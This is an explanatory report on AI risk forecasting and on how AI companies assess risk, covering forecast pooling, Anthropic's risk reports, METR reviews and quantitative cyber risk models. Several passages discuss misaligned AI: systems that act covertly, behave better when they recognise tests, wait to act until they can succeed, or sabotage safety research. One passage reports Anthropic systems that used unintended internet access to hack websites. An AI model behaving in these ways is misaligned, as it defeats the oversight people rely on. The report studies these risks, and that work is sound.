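The correction also removes Ada's veto. Suppose Ada's argument gives (0.70, 0.30, 0), but she accepts a 10 per cent chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, her probabilities would be (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). Her overall probabilities are then (0.67, 0.30, 0.03), and the geometric pool gives self-improvement 21 per cent instead of zero. An analyst should ask Ada to make this correction herself, because applying it for forecasters who have already allowed for their own mistakes would count the same doubt twice.

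### Bayesian model averaging

Equal weights ignore how well each forecaster's model has explained the evidence. Bayesian model averaging uses that information. It starts with a prior probability that each model is the true one, and multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to the observed data:

P(M|data) = P(data|M) P(M) / sum of the same product over all models

The results are the weights for a linear pool of the models' predictions.

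We can treat Ada, Ben and Cleo as three models, each with a prior probability of one third, and update on the study whose result is four times as likely under self-improvement. The relative probability that Ada gave to the result is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03. Ben's figure is 1.60 and Cleo's is 2.80. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 19, 29 and 52 per cent, so a single study raises Cleo's weight by more than half. Averaging the three updated forecasts with these weights gives a 60 per cent probability of self-improvement. Pooling the forecasts linearly before updating gave the same result, because updating a linear pool changes the weights in this way.

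Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the listed models is true. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) show what happens when none is. They drew data from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and applied the method to eight models, the same curve centred on each whole number from 1 to 8. The best forecast would combine several of these models, but as data accumulate, the method puts nearly all the weight on the one centred on 3, which is closest. If the data average exactly 3.4, that model's weight is e^(0.1n) times that of the model centred on 4, where n is the number of observations. The ratio is 2.7 after 10 observations and about 22,000 after 100.

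In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, Minka (2002) calls the method "soft model selection" because it spreads weight over several models only while the data leave open which one is true. In AI forecasting, the method could make an analyst nearly certain of the least bad model even when all the models considered are bad.

The weights also depend on choices that have little to do with evidence. Yao and colleagues give the example of a model with one unknown quantity that is probably between −1 and 1. If the modeller starts by allowing values up to around 100 instead of 10, the model's predictions hardly change, but its weight falls roughly tenfold. Yao and colleagues also found that when they added more copies of the model centred on 4, the method gave that model more weight and predicted worse. Ten AI forecasters who all extrapolate METR's time horizons would together get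 ten times the prior weight of one, unless the analyst corrected for it.

### Stacking

Stacking does not require any of the models to be true. It chooses the weights with which the combined forecast would have done best on past data. In Yao and colleagues' version, an analyst leaves out one observation at a time, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability each model gives to the observation left out. The analyst then looks for the weights that maximise

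(1/n) × sum over observations of log(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ)

Here p₁ is the probability the first model assigned to the observation. The logarithm heavily penalises a combined forecast that assigned almost no probability to something that happened.

Suppose two forecasters have answered the same 20 yes-or-no questions and disagreed on every one. The first gave the correct answer a probability of 80 per cent 11 times and 20 per cent nine times, and the second had the reverse record. Although their records are nearly equal, Bayesian model averaging gives the first forecaster a weight of 94 per cent. It multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to the correct answers, so two extra successes, each with a ratio of 80 to 20, make the first forecaster 4 × 4 = 16 times as likely to have the true model. Stacking gives that forecaster a weight of 58 per cent. The combined forecast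 then puts 55 per cent on the first forecaster's preferred answer, which matches 11 successes in 20.

In Yao and colleagues' example with bell curves, stacking predicted better than Bayesian model averaging except with extremely few observations. Adding copies of a model did not change stacking's results, apart from rounding errors. But stacking needs data, and Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor when there were fewer than five observations for each quantity a model had to estimate.

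Risk analysts in other fields get such data from experts by asking them about quantities whose true values the analysts know or soon will. They use the answers to judge how far to trust each expert on the questions that matter. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 studies of this kind since 2006, in which 516 experts made 6,508 assessments of such quantities, or about 13 each.

### What is missing for AI

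Similar test questions for AI are easy to write, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel already answers many. Scores on these questions could determine how much weight each forecast of the next year's benchmark results or company revenue gets. Forecasts of self-improvement or catastrophe have no past outcomes to be scored against, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over to them.

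AI forecasters also share most of their evidence. They read the same METR measurements, company announcements and scenario reports, so they tend to be wrong together. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, a hundred forecasters are worth 1.25 independent ones.

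Shared evidence also affects the choice of formula. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for people who interpret the same information differently. If each person has separate information, they prefer to multiply the probabilities without taking a root. Three experts who each reach 90 per cent from different evidence should together be more than 90 per cent sure, whereas the linear and geometric pools both stay at 90. But multiplying counts shared evidence several times. Multiplying Ada's, Ben's and Cleo's probabilities for each scenario gives 0.0070, 0.0609 and 0.0012. After rescaling, the probability of steady gains is 88 per cent, although no forecaster put it above 60.

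The most basic problem is that forecasters with different models often answer different questions. *AI 2027* forecasts when AI will automate coding, while *AI as Normal Technology* is about how long organisations take to adapt. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, shows that the usual formulas fail even when the questions overlap. Suppose one person gives three exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Another gives the first two 0.2 and 0.6 and doesn't mention the third. Averaging the available numbers gives 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1.15. Rescaling gives 0.13, 0.43 and 0.43, but this is also wrong, because the second person's answers imply 0.2 for the third outcome. Including that 0.2 gives averages of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35.

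In that example, one person's missing number follows from the others, but usually it does not. A forecast that AI will automate coding in 2028 implies nothing about when hospitals will reorganise their work, so an analyst has to ask the forecaster.

Climate scientists combine models under much better conditions. Research centres run their models with the same assumed emissions and report the same quantities, such as temperature and rainfall. They can compare the results with more than a century of measurements. The models still share code and simplifications, so agreement among twenty of them is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty independent models. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016) give reasons for caution about standard projections of local climate, which matter for choices such as where on the British coast to build a nuclear power station. They propose adding structured expert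 elicitation, a formal procedure for questioning experts about what the models may have missed.

AI forecasters can copy part of this arrangement, though they have nothing like the century of measurements. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios serve as common inputs, and its panellists all estimate the same quantities for each scenario.

### When to pool and when to keep forecasts apart

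The case for pooling is partly arithmetic. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If self-improvement happens, Ada, Ben and Cleo score 0.98, 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.59, while the linear pool scores 0.73² ≈ 0.53. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.13 and the pool scores 0.07. Whenever forecasters disagree, the linear pool beats their average score, whatever the outcome. It doesn't beat the best of them, but nobody knows in advance who that will be. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that the geometric pool typically does better still on real questions. Such comparisons need questions with known answers, so they cannot include human extinction.

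A pooled forecast can also be unlike any of the forecasts that went into it. Without Ben, the pool combines only Ada and Cleo, who give steady gains 29 and 35 per cent. The geometric pool of their views gives that scenario 55 per cent, which makes it the clear favourite. The linear pool gives it 32 per cent and splits the probability almost evenly between all three scenarios. Neither pool shows that Ada and Cleo are each fairly confident of a different outcome.

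In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan, who has elicited judgements from many climate experts, generally prefers to show the range of expert judgement instead of combining it. If experts use very different models of the science, he adds, the combined result may not represent anyone's judgement. This warning applies most strongly when an analyst feeds the combined forecast into a non-linear calculation, because averaging before the calculation gives a different answer from averaging after it.

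Averaging forecasts one step at a time can give the wrong overall risk, even when there are only two probabilities to multiply. Suppose one forecaster gives self-improvement a 60 per cent chance, and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it happens. Another gives 10 per cent and 1 per cent. Their overall risks are 12 and 0.1 per cent, which average about 6. An analyst who averages each step first gets 35 per cent times 10.5 per cent, or 3.7 per cent. This lower figure is wrong because it combines one forecaster's view of how likely self-improvement is with the other's view of how dangerous it would be. The analyst has to calculate each forecaster's overall risk before averaging.

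Analysts can also give the whole range of forecasts as the group's opinion. The survey *Opinion Pooling* covers this approach under the name of imprecise probabilities. For Ada, Ben and Cleo, the range for self-improvement would be 1 to 60 per cent. The range shows how much they disagree, but it is less useful to an official who needs a single number, and one extreme forecaster can make it much wider.

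Pooling works best when forecasters estimate the same quantity, make different mistakes and soon learn the answer. Forecasts of METR's longest time horizon at the end of next year meet at least the first and last conditions. For catastrophe by 2100, a report to ministers should give the sceptics' and the worried group's estimates separately, along with their reasons, because a pooled estimate of 10 per cent would hide what the two groups disagree about.

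## How do AI companies assess risk without knowing which future is coming?

A company about to train or release an AI system can't wait for forecasters to agree. Anthropic has described several possible futures in an essay, Google DeepMind has planned its safety research around a few assumptions about AI progress, and both companies test the systems they already have. Each kind of analysis helps with some decisions, but companies have done little to connect them.

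### Anthropic's three futures

In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic describe three futures. In one, AI progress stalls because current methods reach their limits or chips and electricity run short, while today's AI continues to spread through the economy. Favaro and Clark think this is unlikely, since every capability Anthropic can measure has so far kept rising.

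In another scenario, AI does most AI research work, but people still choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to this future. In the last scenario, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace depends largely on the supply of computing power. Favaro and Clark call this plausible and are especially unsure what would happen to alignment. AI might solve the remaining alignment problems itself, or small faults might grow with each generation until people lose control.

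The essay gives no probabilities or dates. Its three futures differ mainly in how much of AI research AI can do, so they share more of a model with each other than *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* do.

Whether AI will design its own successors depends partly on whether it can learn to judge which experiments are worth running. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when a researcher working with its AI, Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the AI's proposals won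 only about 20 per cent of the time. The test is decent evidence that AI's judgement is improving, but weak evidence that AI could direct research by itself.

Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This condition is the same in all three futures.

Anthropic's March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* divides the future into scenarios differently, by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic case, existing training methods are nearly enough. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible, but a great deal of scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can make such AI safe, and Anthropic's task would be to gather evidence of the danger and warn the world.

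The risk depends on both how hard alignment is (the 2023 cases) and how far AI takes over research (the 2026 futures), because AI that builds its own successors is much less dangerous if alignment is easy. Combining the cases with the futures gives nine possibilities, and neither essay gives the likelihood of any of them.

### Google DeepMind's planning assumptions

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how Google DeepMind plans to prevent AI from severely harming humanity. They had to choose between safety methods with strong theoretical guarantees, which may not be ready in time, and rougher methods that developers can use sooner. The choice depends on how AI will develop, so they state their assumptions about that.

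| Assumption | What DeepMind does because of it | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fundamental limits AI to human ability | Uses AI to help people supervise AI | People could have supervised AI without this help |
| Powerful AI may plausibly arrive by 2030 | Prefers measures that fit today's training methods and are quick to introduce | There was time to develop more thorough methods |
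| AI may speed up AI research in a runaway loop | Prepares to let AI do some of the safety work | People had more time to react than the plan allowed for |
| AI's general capabilities don't jump when computing power and research effort grow gradually | Tests its approach as AI improves and plans only for the next few steps up in scale | The next system may have dangerous abilities that nobody has prepared for |

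If AI stays at human level, arrives late or doesn't accelerate research, DeepMind will mostly have wasted effort. But a mistake about what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, the assumption that AI won't improve in large, sudden jumps, could be dangerous. They admit that if AI went in a single step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very probably have missed some major problem. They rely on continuity because progress hasn't looked that abrupt so far.

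Progress can be continuous and still fast. Suppose a company repeats its safety tests whenever effective compute has grown tenfold. The tests are a year apart if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but only four months apart if faster AI research raises that growth to a thousandfold a year. Capabilities could rise just as smoothly from one test to the next in both cases, but in the second the company has a third of the time to fix what it finds.

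A dangerous ability can also appear quickly while the skills behind it improve gradually. Suppose an AI system has to get all 20 steps of a task right. It would complete the task 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent of the time if it were 90 per cent reliable on each step, and 82 per cent of the time if it were 99 per cent reliable. Testers who measure only the whole task would see a sudden jump, so they should measure the steps as well.

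The plan covers misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment. It leaves out harm that AI causes by mistake, because Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe cases very rare. It also leaves out structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and which none of them could have prevented alone. They argue that an AI developer can do little about these risks without new norms or institutions. Leaving them out is reasonable for one company's research plan, but the plan therefore deals much better with the dangers in *AI 2027* than with a future in which hospitals, banks and power companies gradually hand over too many decisions to AI.

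### How Anthropic rates its existing systems

Anthropic also writes risk reports on systems it has already built. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's systems would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has separate sections on misalignment, on AI that automates research, and on chemical and biological weapons. It covers systems that existed on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2.

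The misalignment section defines a computation inside an AI system as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Honest mistakes don't count. Anthropic considers eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or undermining decisions in major governments.

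It then splits misalignment into types and breaks down the risk from each one:

Risk = P(this type occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it affects a broad range of situations, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions so narrow that training and testing could miss them. The report makes eight numbered claims, most of which rate part of the total risk.

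| Source of risk | Anthropic's judgement before mitigation | Would Anthropic prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Misalignment that someone creates on purpose | Risk is low (Claim 8) | Included in Claim 8 |

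Claim 7 is that considering the eight routes is enough. Claim 1, which supports most of the other claims, is that the systems are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This means they probably couldn't plan and carry out something harmful without leaving signs that Anthropic would notice. Anthropic says it has seen no sign of severe misalignment, but that is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed any signs of it.

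The known, pervasive and context-dependent types cover all accidental misalignment without overlapping, whereas few lists of AI futures cover every possibility without overlap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the formula is true by definition but doubts its usefulness, because nobody knows how to measure the terms.

Anthropic concludes that the claims suggest a very low risk from the types and routes it covers, but rates the risk as "low" to allow for its uncertainty. The previous rating was "very low", and Axios reported that Anthropic raised it because of recent cybersecurity incidents (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

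### What the words add up to

Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. The IPCC ties such words to numbers: "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10 per cent. If one reader of Claim 3 takes "very unlikely" to mean 10 per cent and another takes it to mean 0.1 per cent, their estimates of that risk differ by a factor of a hundred. "Low" expected harm is even vaguer, because it combines a probability with an amount of harm without specifying either.

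Even without numbers, the total risk can't be rated lower than any of its parts. Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as low, so the total is at least low, whatever the other claims show. Mowshowitz therefore rejects Anthropic's view that its arguments probably still support a rating of "very low". His objection is correct if "low" means the same in Claim 8 as in the overall rating.

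Claim 3 is an example of how Anthropic combines evidence. Its four parts are based on experience with earlier systems, experiments that deliberately produced misalignment, how the new systems were trained, and tests of the new systems. Anthropic rates severe pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds taken alone, and "very unlikely" on all four together.

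Whether that is justified depends on how independent the four parts are. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, and each part alone would lower the probability to 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. If the four are independent, the combined odds are

(1/3)⁴ = 1/81

which is a probability of about 1.2 per cent. If all four merely repeat the same observation, the probability stays at 25 per cent. The truth is probably in between, since the experiments add something new, but the evidence from earlier systems and from the latest tests both depend on misalignment being visible to Anthropic.

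The same dependence affects mitigation. Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, severe pervasive misalignment has a 1.2 per cent chance of existing and a 20 per cent chance of escaping prevention if it does. If Claim 1 is false, suppose the figures are 25 and 90 per cent, because a company can't easily stop what it can't see. A reader who gives Claim 1 a 90 per cent chance of being true should calculate

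0.9 × 0.012 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 2.5 per cent

That figure is about ten times the 0.24 per cent a reader would get by assuming Claim 1 is true. The calculation applies Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments. Anthropic accepts the underlying point, since it writes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice every problem. In one set of tests, Anthropic's systems had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old records after a serious incident at OpenAI. The episode doesn't refute Claim 1, because the systems weren't hiding anything, but it does make the absence of observed problems weaker evidence that none occurred, since problems can go unnoticed when nobody checks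 the records.

### The limitations Anthropic lists

Anthropic names four main ways its misalignment assessment could be wrong. Its systems may be better at acting covertly than it believes. They may recognise tests more often than it believes, and behave better in them. Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Capabilities and behaviour may also change suddenly as systems get larger.

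Google DeepMind's continuity assumption rules out sudden changes in capability, but a sudden change in behaviour could cause trouble even if the assumption holds. Mowshowitz argues that an AI system that understands the consequences of getting caught may not attempt something harmful until it expects to succeed, which could be long after it gained the ability. People often behave this way when they get only one chance. This is a conjecture about future systems, but if it is right, years of good behaviour at lower levels of capability would be poor evidence of how systems will behave at the next level.

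### What METR concluded

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low but questioned Anthropic's methodology, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

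Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their agreement therefore shows that knowledgeable readers found the report persuasive, not that they had checked the evidence behind it.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July systems was low, but found it plausible that those systems had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In both reviews, METR accepted the overall rating but had doubts about how Anthropic reached or interpreted it. "Low" covers such a wide range of risk that even quite large errors in the reasoning may not change the rating.

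### Thresholds at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The nearest equivalents at Google DeepMind and OpenAI are frameworks built around capability thresholds. Shah and colleagues describe how DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework handles misuse. The company decides which abilities would let someone cause severe harm and chooses test scores that would indicate them. If a system scores below the threshold, DeepMind can argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. If it scores above, the company adds safeguards and has testers try to get around them. Shah and colleagues say this testing of safeguards can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but concede that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

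The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A system that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

Unlike a rating of "low", a threshold specifies what staff should do next. But it doesn't measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, so nobody can compare the companies' results directly. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to assess Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the same basis, looking at the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside them.

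### Do the scenarios enter the risk estimates?

One of Anthropic's three futures does appear in the automated research section of its August report. Anthropic describes the most acute danger there as a feedback loop that multiplies the effective scale of AI development by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. At the upper end, effective compute would grow tenfold about every five weeks. Anthropic writes that its staff have no consensus on how likely harms from automated research are, but calls effects of this size "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly all the research that humans do. So Anthropic uses the scenario to decide which danger to look for, but takes no number from it for a risk estimate.

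Shah and colleagues at DeepMind suggest that a company can use forecasts of when AI will reach a dangerous-capability threshold to decide when to have its safeguards ready. This requires a date for each threshold, but not an agreed view of the whole future.

A company could go further and publish a risk estimate for each scenario, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did for slow and rapid progress. Suppose Anthropic put the risk from its next few systems at 0.1 per cent if progress stalls, 0.5 per cent if people keep directing the research and 5 per cent if AI builds its own successors. One reader gives these futures probabilities of 10, 70 and 20 per cent:

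0.10 × 0.1 + 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 5 = 1.36 per cent

Another reader assigns the three futures probabilities of 10, 85 and 5 per cent, and gets 0.69 per cent. Anthropic would contribute what it knows about its own systems, and readers who disagree about the future could each use their own probabilities. The company would first have to define the three futures so that exactly one of them occurs.

Benefits are even harder to include in the calculation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two international standards that define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, counts opportunities as well as losses, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, counts only the probability and severity of harm. The paper gives priority to the safety standard for frontier AI because protecting human life is the main objective.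 Anthropic's definition of misalignment risk also counts only harm. The company's report discusses the benefits of its work separately, but nobody can subtract a "low" risk from a benefit to see whether a system is worth building. Quantitative risk models could at least express the harm in units such as deaths or dollars.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard process in which an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, then estimates the risk, compares the two, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable. They find that companies' emerging practices for frontier AI often don't fit this process, and that most AI standards were written for narrower systems. They distinguish problems that experts don't yet know how to solve from those where companies fail to apply what is already agreed. Estimating the probability of recursive self-improvement is clearly a problem of the first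 kind. Undefined ratings look more like the second, since Anthropic could say what it means by "low" without settling any scientific question.

### Why companies assess present systems first

Companies have good reasons to start with the systems they have, since they can test them and outsiders can check the results. Shah and colleagues prefer to work on risks where they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, and to leave more speculative ones for later research. If AI capabilities improve without large jumps, companies will also find mistakes in their approach with each generation of AI before the next one makes those mistakes more dangerous.

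Anthropic's misalignment section likewise covers only present systems, although some of its eight routes involve future ones. For example, a misaligned system could corrupt the data used to train its successors.

But the decision to train a new system depends on what that system will be like. Mowshowitz would have liked the report to estimate the risk from future systems and say what Anthropic needs to do about it. The rating also goes out of date quickly. METR's review of the misalignment section came out 14 weeks after the report's cut-off date of 15 July. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimates, they grew about 1.7-fold in that time.

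Anthropic assesses new systems before its staff use them widely, and it first tried Model 2 in a limited setting. These early reviews are much shorter than the full report, and most of their evidence comes from unfinished versions of the system. They therefore assume continuity on a small scale, meaning that the finished system behaves much like the versions before it. They also come too late to inform the decision to train the system.

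It is hard to tell what the August rating changed. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but was not broadly slowing development. The company could have several reasons for keeping a system internal, and the report doesn't give a level of risk at which Anthropic would delay training the next one.

The course of AI progress also affects how much a company can learn from its current systems. If progress stalls, the next system will resemble the current one, and a careful assessment of Mythos 5 will remain useful for years. If AI begins to build its own successors, the same assessment could be out of date within weeks, at the time when the decision whether to continue matters most.

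## How can risk be estimated when some harms have not been thought of?

Anthropic's August risk report considers eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe, and its rating depends on the claim that those eight are enough. Every risk estimate depends on such a list, because an analyst can give a probability only to an event someone has described. The list for advanced AI is incomplete, because many of the harms AI could cause have never happened and nobody has yet imagined some of them.

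### The missing part of the list

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the set of possible large-scale harms the catastrophic event space. They compare AI with medicine, where this set is mostly known. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it costs to treat. With AI, the odds are uncertain and some of the harms themselves are unknown.

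People tend to judge harms they haven't thought of by harms that have already happened. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem", which they take from the writer Nassim Taleb, for the belief that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. Suppose a town builds its flood wall to the height of the worst flood in the past 50 years. Even if the climate stays the same, the next 50 years are as likely as the past 50 to bring the worst flood of the whole century, so there is an even chance that a flood will rise above the wall in that time. The problem is worse for AI because AI keeps changing, which makes past harm a poor guide to future harm.

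### Stories and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those "God alone knows". They propose a routine for moving events from the third group to the second. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimate how often it would occur and how much damage it would do. The agency adds their figures to its estimate of the total risk, publishes the result and starts on the next story. Meanwhile, the underwriters keep revising their figures for disasters that actually happen.

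The idea comes from terrorism insurance. In 2024, the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. No such attack has taken place, but the scenario specifies the street corner, time and wind direction, so an insurer can work out which of its customers would be affected.

This is a good precedent for estimating losses but a weaker one for estimating likelihoods, because the programme is mainly about losses. An attack with exactly these details will almost certainly never happen, so an underwriter would have to estimate the frequency of a class of similar attacks, and someone would have to decide which attacks belong in it.

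Carpenter and colleagues want one group of people to write the stories and another to estimate how likely they are. Writers who spend months on a disaster may come to think it likely, and a regulator who believed them might ban a useful technology. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can more easily give a gripping story a very low probability. The stories should also include a turning point at which someone could have prevented the disaster, so that governments learn where to act.

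### The formal model

Carpenter and colleagues borrow their mathematics from insurance. The total loss from one kind of catastrophe up to time t is

J(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of catastrophes up to that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and cause an average loss of ξ each. The expected loss per year is therefore λ × ξ. For events that have happened, an analyst can estimate λ by dividing the number of events by the years observed. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both λ and ξ. The overall estimate is the sum of the expected losses from all observed and imagined kinds of catastrophe.

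The model also gives the error of an analyst who relies on history. Suppose such an analyst would notice an imagined risk anyway with probability π. On average, the analyst's estimate is then too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If underwriters expect a 100-billion-dollar disaster once in 50 years, the expected loss is 2 billion dollars a year. An analyst with a 30 per cent chance of thinking of that disaster would underestimate the loss by 1.4 billion dollars a year on average. But this calculation assumes that the underwriters' figures are correct. It mostly restates that leaving items out of a sum makes the total smaller, and it can't show whether the sizes given to the imagined harms are right.

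Carpenter and colleagues would keep commissioning stories as long as the next one is worth more than it costs. They acknowledge several weaknesses. Disasters may come in clusters, for example after criminals discover a new method, but the model assumes that one disaster doesn't make another more likely. Story writers may keep returning to familiar or dramatic themes. A misaligned AI could read the published stories and do something that isn't in them, so some stories might have to stay secret. The process also deliberately ignores slow changes in risk, so it suits a sudden disaster much better than a future in which hospitals and banks gradually hand over too many decisions to AI.

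The estimate still leaves out everything that nobody has imagined. A method that ecologists use to count fish could show roughly how many scenarios are missing. Suppose two teams separately write 20 and 15 scenarios, and five appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's scenarios, so its 15 may be a quarter of all there are, or 60 in total. The teams have 30 different scenarios between them, so about 30 are missing. That estimate is probably too low, because people who read the same books think of the same disasters, and some harms may be equally hard for everyone to imagine.

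### How a quantitative risk model works

A risk model breaks one harm into stages, with an estimate for each. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published a six-step method for building such models (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*).

The modellers first choose a scenario, which here means one kind of attacker, target and attack. They then break it into quantities they can estimate. For cybercrime, these are

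expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of passing each stage, because an attacker has to get through all of them. In the third step, the modellers use crime statistics and past cases to estimate a baseline, which is the value of each quantity in a world without AI.

Next they choose a measure of AI capability, usually a test with tasks of increasing difficulty. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times produces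 a distribution, which supports statements such as "there is a 90 per cent chance that yearly damage will exceed a billion dollars".

### The numbers for one crime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models built with this method. One covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals steal and lock a company's files and demand money. In the model's baseline, where criminals don't use AI, 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year. About 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed, and each successful attack costs the victim about $800,000, most of it for recovery.

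10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The modellers checked the baseline against real payments. If everyone in this criminal business earned as much as the members of these 10 groups, ransoms would total roughly $600 million a year. The actual worldwide total in 2024 was $813 million.

The table compares some of the baseline values with estimates for attackers who have unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025. Ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

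| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) |
| Chance of spreading through the victim's network | 65% (50 to 80%) | 70% (45 to 86%) |
| Chance of locking the victim's files | 80% (60 to 90%) | 82% (69 to 93%) |
| Chance of getting through all nine stages | 6.4% | about 11% |
| Recovery cost | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) |
| Average ransom, counting victims who don't pay | $0.17m | $0.21m |

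The 11 per cent is the product of the most likely values for the nine stages. If each group still made 200 attempts, the yearly damage would be

12 × 200 × 0.11 × $0.9 million ≈ $240 million

Small improvements at several stages and a few extra criminals have together more than doubled the damage. But multiplying the most likely values only roughly estimates the average. The number of groups is most likely 12 but could be 58, so its average is well above 12. The computer simulation accounts for this.

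The estimates with AI also depend heavily on who makes them. The nine human experts covered only this model, because it required 50 estimates from each of them. For all nine models, Murray and colleagues had an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security specialists, and the table uses its answers. The AI's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. However, its estimates of numbers and costs were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the AI's. The 240 million dollars could therefore be far too low.

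AI increased the risk in seven of the nine models. It reduced the risk in the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The reduction also came partly from a flaw in the method, in how the AI stated its uncertainty. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

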